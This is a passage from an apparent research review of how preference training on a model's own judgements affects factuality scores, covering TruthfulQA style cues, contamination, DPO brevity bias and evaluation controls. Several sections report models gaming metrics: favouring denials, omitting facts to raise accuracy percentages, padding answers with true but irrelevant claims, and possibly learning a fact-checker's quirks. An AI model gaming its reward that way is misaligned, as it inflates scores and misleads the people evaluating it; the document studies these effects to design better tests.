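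Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, separated style from knowledge more cleanly. They described each answer by six features: whether it opens with a negation, how many negations it contains, how much it hedges, how many words it has, how long its tokens are, and how varied its vocabulary is. A simple classifier that used only these features correctly labelled 68.9% of the answers as true or false, compared with 50% for guessing. Without the count of negations, its accuracy was 62.5%. According to the project's web page, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones.

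Denial is often the right response to a question about a misconception, so the pattern is not simply a mistake by the benchmark's creators, but it does mean that a model can score higher by becoming more inclined to deny things. To test this, Namjoo and colleagues built 131 questions whose false answers carry the cues and whose true answers are plain assertions. A classifier built on Llama-3.2-3B and trained on TruthfulQA got only 26.7% of these right, far worse than guessing. When they trained it on a subset of TruthfulQA without the most lopsided pairs, it got 45.0% right. Five of the nine kinds of classifier they tried improved significantly.

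So training on TruthfulQA's own answers can teach a model their wording, which is a direct concern for Zhang and colleagues' multiple-choice result. It is a less direct concern for GRATH, whose pairs are answers to school science questions, but a model that learns to reject plausible misconceptions might well end up favouring denials too.

The cleaned subset keeps 476 of the 790 pairs, and the six features are nearly useless on it. It ranks 14 open models in almost the same order as the full set does (rank correlation 0.915). Rescoring models on the subset before and after training on self-generated pairs would show how much of their gain remains.

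The six features may miss other cues. In the forum thread *How does an LLM explain it's unsupervised labelling of TruthfulQA?*, a commenter notes that a model labelling the benchmark without supervision relied heavily on whether an answer was "nuanced" or "exaggerated". This is one informal observation, but relying on such cues is a plausible way for a method such as Wen and colleagues' ICM to reach high accuracy on this dataset and lower accuracy on others.

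Other benchmarks have worse problems. Namjoo and colleagues found that the hallucinated answers in HaluEval's question-answering set average 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3, so counting words is nearly enough to tell them apart.

### Questions the model has already seen

A model's training text may include TruthfulQA's questions and answers. *Benchmark Inflation* (2024) tests for this with new questions that closely resemble the benchmark's Misconceptions category. If a model does better on the original questions than on the new ones, it has probably seen the originals. The paper applies this test to 20 models and reports substantial inflation in each of the three it examines more closely.

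The extent of contamination varies by model. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) tests models by having them reconstruct a hidden part of a benchmark item. On TruthfulQA, Google's gemma-7b scored above 0.4 for similarity to the original wording, the threshold for counting a model as contaminated, while Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.03.

Benchmark contamination inflates scores both before and after preference training, so it doesn't produce a gain by itself. But the training could make a model more likely to give answers it memorised from the benchmark, and any resulting gain would not carry over to new questions.

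### Choosing better and writing worse

Lin and colleagues designed TruthfulQA mainly to test written answers, with multiple choice as an additional task. Zhang and colleagues tested both, and for Llama-2 the results went in opposite directions. The table gives percentages, and its last three columns cover written answers of a sentence or two, which a fine-tuned GPT-3 model graded.

| Ranking used to train Llama-2 | Multiple choice | True | Informative | True and informative |
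|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 28.90 | 50.41 | 88.22 | 39.04 |
| p(True), untuned | 43.15 | 44.52 | 94.93 | 41.10 |
| Largest group of samples | 42.47 | 44.38 | 97.81 | 42.33 |
| p(True), tuned on answer keys | 44.10 | 55.07 | 98.08 | 53.42 |

Training on the untuned judgement raised multiple-choice accuracy by 14 points but lowered the share of true written answers by six points, or about 43 fewer true answers on the 735 test questions. Training on the largest group of samples had almost the same effect.

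The drop in truthfulness came with a rise in informativeness. Before training, 11.4% of the answers were true but uninformative, such as "I have no comment". Afterwards, 3.4% were. The share of true, informative answers rose by 2.1 percentage points and the share of false ones by 5.9, or nearly three more false answers for each additional true, informative one. If a true, informative answer earns one point and a true but uninformative one earns zero, the training made the model worse if a false answer loses more than about a third of a point.

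The external answer keys made a large difference. The tuned version scored about 12 points higher than the untuned one on true, informative answers, but only one point higher on multiple choice. Someone who looked only at the multiple-choice scores would conclude that the answer keys added almost nothing.

Zhang and colleagues trained separately for choosing answers and for writing them. The same judgement helped when applied to the benchmark's options, but not clearly when applied to the model's own samples. Because the training was separate, the table doesn't show a single model that chooses well and writes badly. GRATH did show that divergence within a single model, in its second round.

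Llama-1 did better. Its share of true written answers rose from 30.40% to 42.88% with the untuned judgement, and its share of answers that were both true and informative rose from 26.90% to 41.51%. The figures for the unmodified Llama-1 come from earlier papers, so part of the increase could come from differences in how the models were evaluated.

A change of a few points could also be the judge's error. Lin and colleagues report that their GPT-3 judge matched human judgments on 90% to 96% of answers from models it hadn't been trained on. Preference training changes a model's style, and the judge may be less accurate on the new style. A fall of six points is therefore only suggestive, even though it appeared with more than one ranking.

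Some studies score written answers by their similarity to reference answers instead of using a trained judge. *No One Size Fits All* (2026) describes the score as the answer's similarity to the closest true reference minus its similarity to the closest false one. This favors answers worded like the true references, so it has much the same weakness as the multiple-choice scores.

Chandak and colleagues recommend answer matching, in which the model answers without seeing any options and a second model checks whether the answer means the same as a reference. They tested this on maths problems, where a program can verify the answers. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement with the program, a matcher with 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97. DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion parameters, scored 0.72 when it judged answers without a reference, and multiple choice scored 0.26. Most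 of the multiple-choice errors gave a model credit for problems it couldn't solve by itself. Matching works best when a question has one specific answer. For the mirror question, a matcher would need a list of true answers and a list of false ones, and some answers would still be on neither list.

### What a percentage of correct facts leaves out

For longer texts, the usual score is FActScore or a similar measure of the percentage of claims that are correct. Suppose a model writes biographies with 20 claims each. Ten of them are correct 95% of the time and the other ten 50% of the time, so the model scores 72.5%. If it learns to leave out the second ten, its score rises to 95%, even though it has gained no knowledge. Each biography then contains, on average, five fewer correct claims and five fewer wrong ones.

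Counting correct and wrong facts separately exposes this. If the number of correct facts rises and the number of wrong ones falls, the model has clearly improved. If both fall, the model may have dropped mostly wrong facts, or it may simply have written less. Tian and colleagues' confidence-trained model cut wrong facts much more than correct ones, so it was at least selective. The results for Zhang and colleagues' biographies are less favourable.

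| Ranking used in training | Llama-1: correct | wrong | Llama-2: correct | wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 7.70 | 16.92 | 8.84 | 12.65 |
| p(True), untuned | 6.21 | 13.19 | 8.46 | 11.17 |
| p(True), tuned on answer keys | 8.54 | 13.49 | 12.12 | 14.44 |

After training on its own untuned judgement, Llama-1 wrote 19% fewer correct facts and 22% fewer wrong ones, which is nearly what deleting a fifth of its facts at random would have done. Llama-2 was more selective, writing 4% fewer correct facts and 12% fewer wrong ones. With the tuned judgement, Llama-2 wrote more wrong facts than before but also many more correct ones, so the percentage of its facts that were correct rose by six points. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm the additional wrong facts do.

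A simple baseline would help with the mixed cases: the untrained model's biographies, with the lowest-confidence facts deleted until they are as short as the trained model's. If the trained model's biographies contain no more correct facts than these shortened ones, the model has learned only to omit facts. That could still be useful, since omitting doubtful facts during writing takes less compute than checking them afterwards.

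### How DPO exploits length

Brevity can also enter through the preference pairs. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, explain that the more factual of two answers tends to be the shorter one, because it lacks the false statements. DPO can then learn to prefer short answers, and the model's answers become much shorter. (This Chen is the author of neither GRATH nor DICE.)

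They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason before answering factual questions. Their labels come from outside the model being trained. VeriScore, an automatic fact-checker, splits each answer into claims, and another model checks the claims against Google search results. They first used supervised fine-tuning on the most accurate of ten answers to each question. For DPO, they sampled ten new answers to each question and considered only pairs that differed by more than ten percentage points in the share of correct claims and by no more than about 10% in length. They kept the pair with the largest difference in the share of correct claims and dropped the question if no pair qualified.

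They compared DPO with online reinforcement learning, in which the model writes new answers throughout training and the fact-checker scores them as they come. For an answer with F correct claims out of T, the full reward is

F/(T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · (1 if the answer beats the original model's, otherwise 0)

The first term measures accuracy and the second the amount of detail. A language model assigns the third, which is meant to keep the answer relevant. The table gives averages over six sets of questions. The last column is the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

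| Training | % of claims correct | Correct claims | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | 23.5 | 50.0 |
| Fine-tuning on the most accurate answers | 55.9 | 17.5 | 51.0 |
| The same, then DPO | 67.8 | 25.7 | 37.8 |
| Online, accuracy only | 69.7 | 30.0 | 43.5 |
| Online, accuracy and detail | 74.5 | 38.3 | 36.9 |
| Online, accuracy and relevance | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4 |

Fine-tuning on the most accurate answers reduced the number of correct claims by a quarter, as one would expect when answers are ranked only by the percentage of their claims that are correct. DPO with the safeguards restored the detail and raised accuracy further, but GPT-4o still preferred the original model's answers most of the time.

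The online results suggest a reason. When the model was rewarded for accuracy and detail, it scored best on both but worst on preference, because it had learned to add true but irrelevant statements. In an early experiment, when asked about the lawyer Leon Wildes, it said he was an immigration attorney and then listed correct facts about immigration law. So counting correct and wrong facts separately is not enough, and somebody also has to check that the facts answer the question.

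Online training with the relevance term gave the best overall result, but the comparison with DPO doesn't isolate the training method, because the DPO pairs were chosen without considering relevance. Adding the relevance term to online training accounts for 10.9 points of the 16.6-point difference in preference, and the other 5.7 separate DPO from online training on accuracy alone. Choosing DPO pairs for relevance as well as accuracy might close most of the gap.

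Online training on accuracy alone also increased the number of correct claims, which seems to contradict the worry about brevity. The reason may be the extra 1 in the denominator, which Chen, Kulikov and colleagues added to avoid dividing by zero. With it, one correct claim out of one scores 0.5 while nine out of nine scores 0.9, so very short answers lose part of the reward.

No human checked the results, and versions of VeriScore both guided the training and measured its success. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used different models for the two roles, which reduces but doesn't remove the risk that the trained model merely learned the checker's quirks.

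The two safeguards on DPO pairs need no external information, so they would also work for self-generated pairs. FactTune-MC could require the two responses in each pair to have a minimum difference in confidence and a similar length, without any other change.

### Newer tests

TruthfulQA is now too easy to reveal differences between the strongest models. In January 2025, its creators judged that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human performance on the two-option version, and much stronger models have appeared since.

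SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, asks short factual questions that each have a single answer. A grader marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. SimpleQA Verified, a 2025 revision by Google researchers, has 1,000 questions with corrected labels and less repetition. In both, the model writes its own answer, and declining counts as neither a success nor an error. Most of the questions concern obscure facts rather than popular misconceptions, so the typical mistake is an invented detail. In January 2026, *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* still described frontier models as struggling to answer most SimpleQA questions correctly, though this may have changed since.

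On this kind of question, as with unknown birthdays, training on self-generated pairs can add few correct answers. It could still turn some incorrect answers into refusals, but only if the ranking placed refusals above answers with a weak majority, and none of the rankings described so far does that.

Whether refusing to answer improves a model's score depends on the penalty for wrong answers. If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong one loses k points and a refusal earns nothing, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds k/(1 + k). That threshold is 50% for a one-point penalty and 75% for a three-point penalty. Reporting results at several penalties would show whether training had improved the model's knowledge or only changed how often it guesses.

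Benchmarks that separate honesty from accuracy, such as MASK, would help test whether training a model on its own judgement makes it state its existing beliefs more reliably. If it does, honesty should improve while the accuracy of those beliefs stays about the same.

GRATH, FactTune-MC and Self-Alignment for Factuality all predate SimpleQA. Their published truthfulness results cover TruthfulQA, biographies and medical questions, and come from models that were small even at the time. These results therefore give no direct evidence of how well the methods would work on obscure facts, when guessing is penalized, or with a current model.

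### Controls for a convincing test

Comparing the model before and after training can't separate the effect of its judgement from the effects of everything else that changes during training. The following controls would separate them if every run used the same questions, the same number of steps and several random seeds.

- Shuffled labels. Keep the pairs, but decide at random which answer is chosen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model scores 30% before training, 36% after training on shuffled labels and 44% after training on its own. Then six of the 14 points come from the format of the training, and only eight from the model's judgement.
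- External labels on the same pairs. Keep the texts and let an answer key do the ranking. If the score in the same example is 50%, better judgement could add another six points. FactTune has a control of this kind, because Tian and colleagues ranked the same biographies by confidence and by Wikipedia. GRATH's comparison with the answers from ARC-Challenge changed the texts as well as the labels.
- Style-matched pairs. Before training, see whether a simple classifier can tell chosen answers from rejected ones by length, negation and hedging. If it can, remove the most lopsided pairs until it can't, as Namjoo and colleagues did with the benchmark. This needs no answer key. It may discard some real information, since denials are sometimes right, so results with and without the filter are both worth reporting.
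- Written answers. Have the model answer new questions in its own words, and report how many answers are true, false and non-committal. For long texts, report the numbers of correct and wrong facts and whether they are relevant. People should mark a sample without knowing which model wrote what, in case the automatic judge favours one style.
- Unrelated abilities. Bhatt, Chinchure and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Aware Model Adaptation via Feedback-Guided Optimization*, cite evidence that even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety behaviour, and that fine-tuning can increase hallucination on unfamiliar questions. Tests of refusal, reasoning and general knowledge should therefore accompany any claim about truthfulness. HellaSwag, one of GRATH's checks, is a poor choice for this, because Chandak and colleagues' classifier scored 87% on it from the options alone. A model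 could lose a good deal of its ability to follow a text before that score fell.
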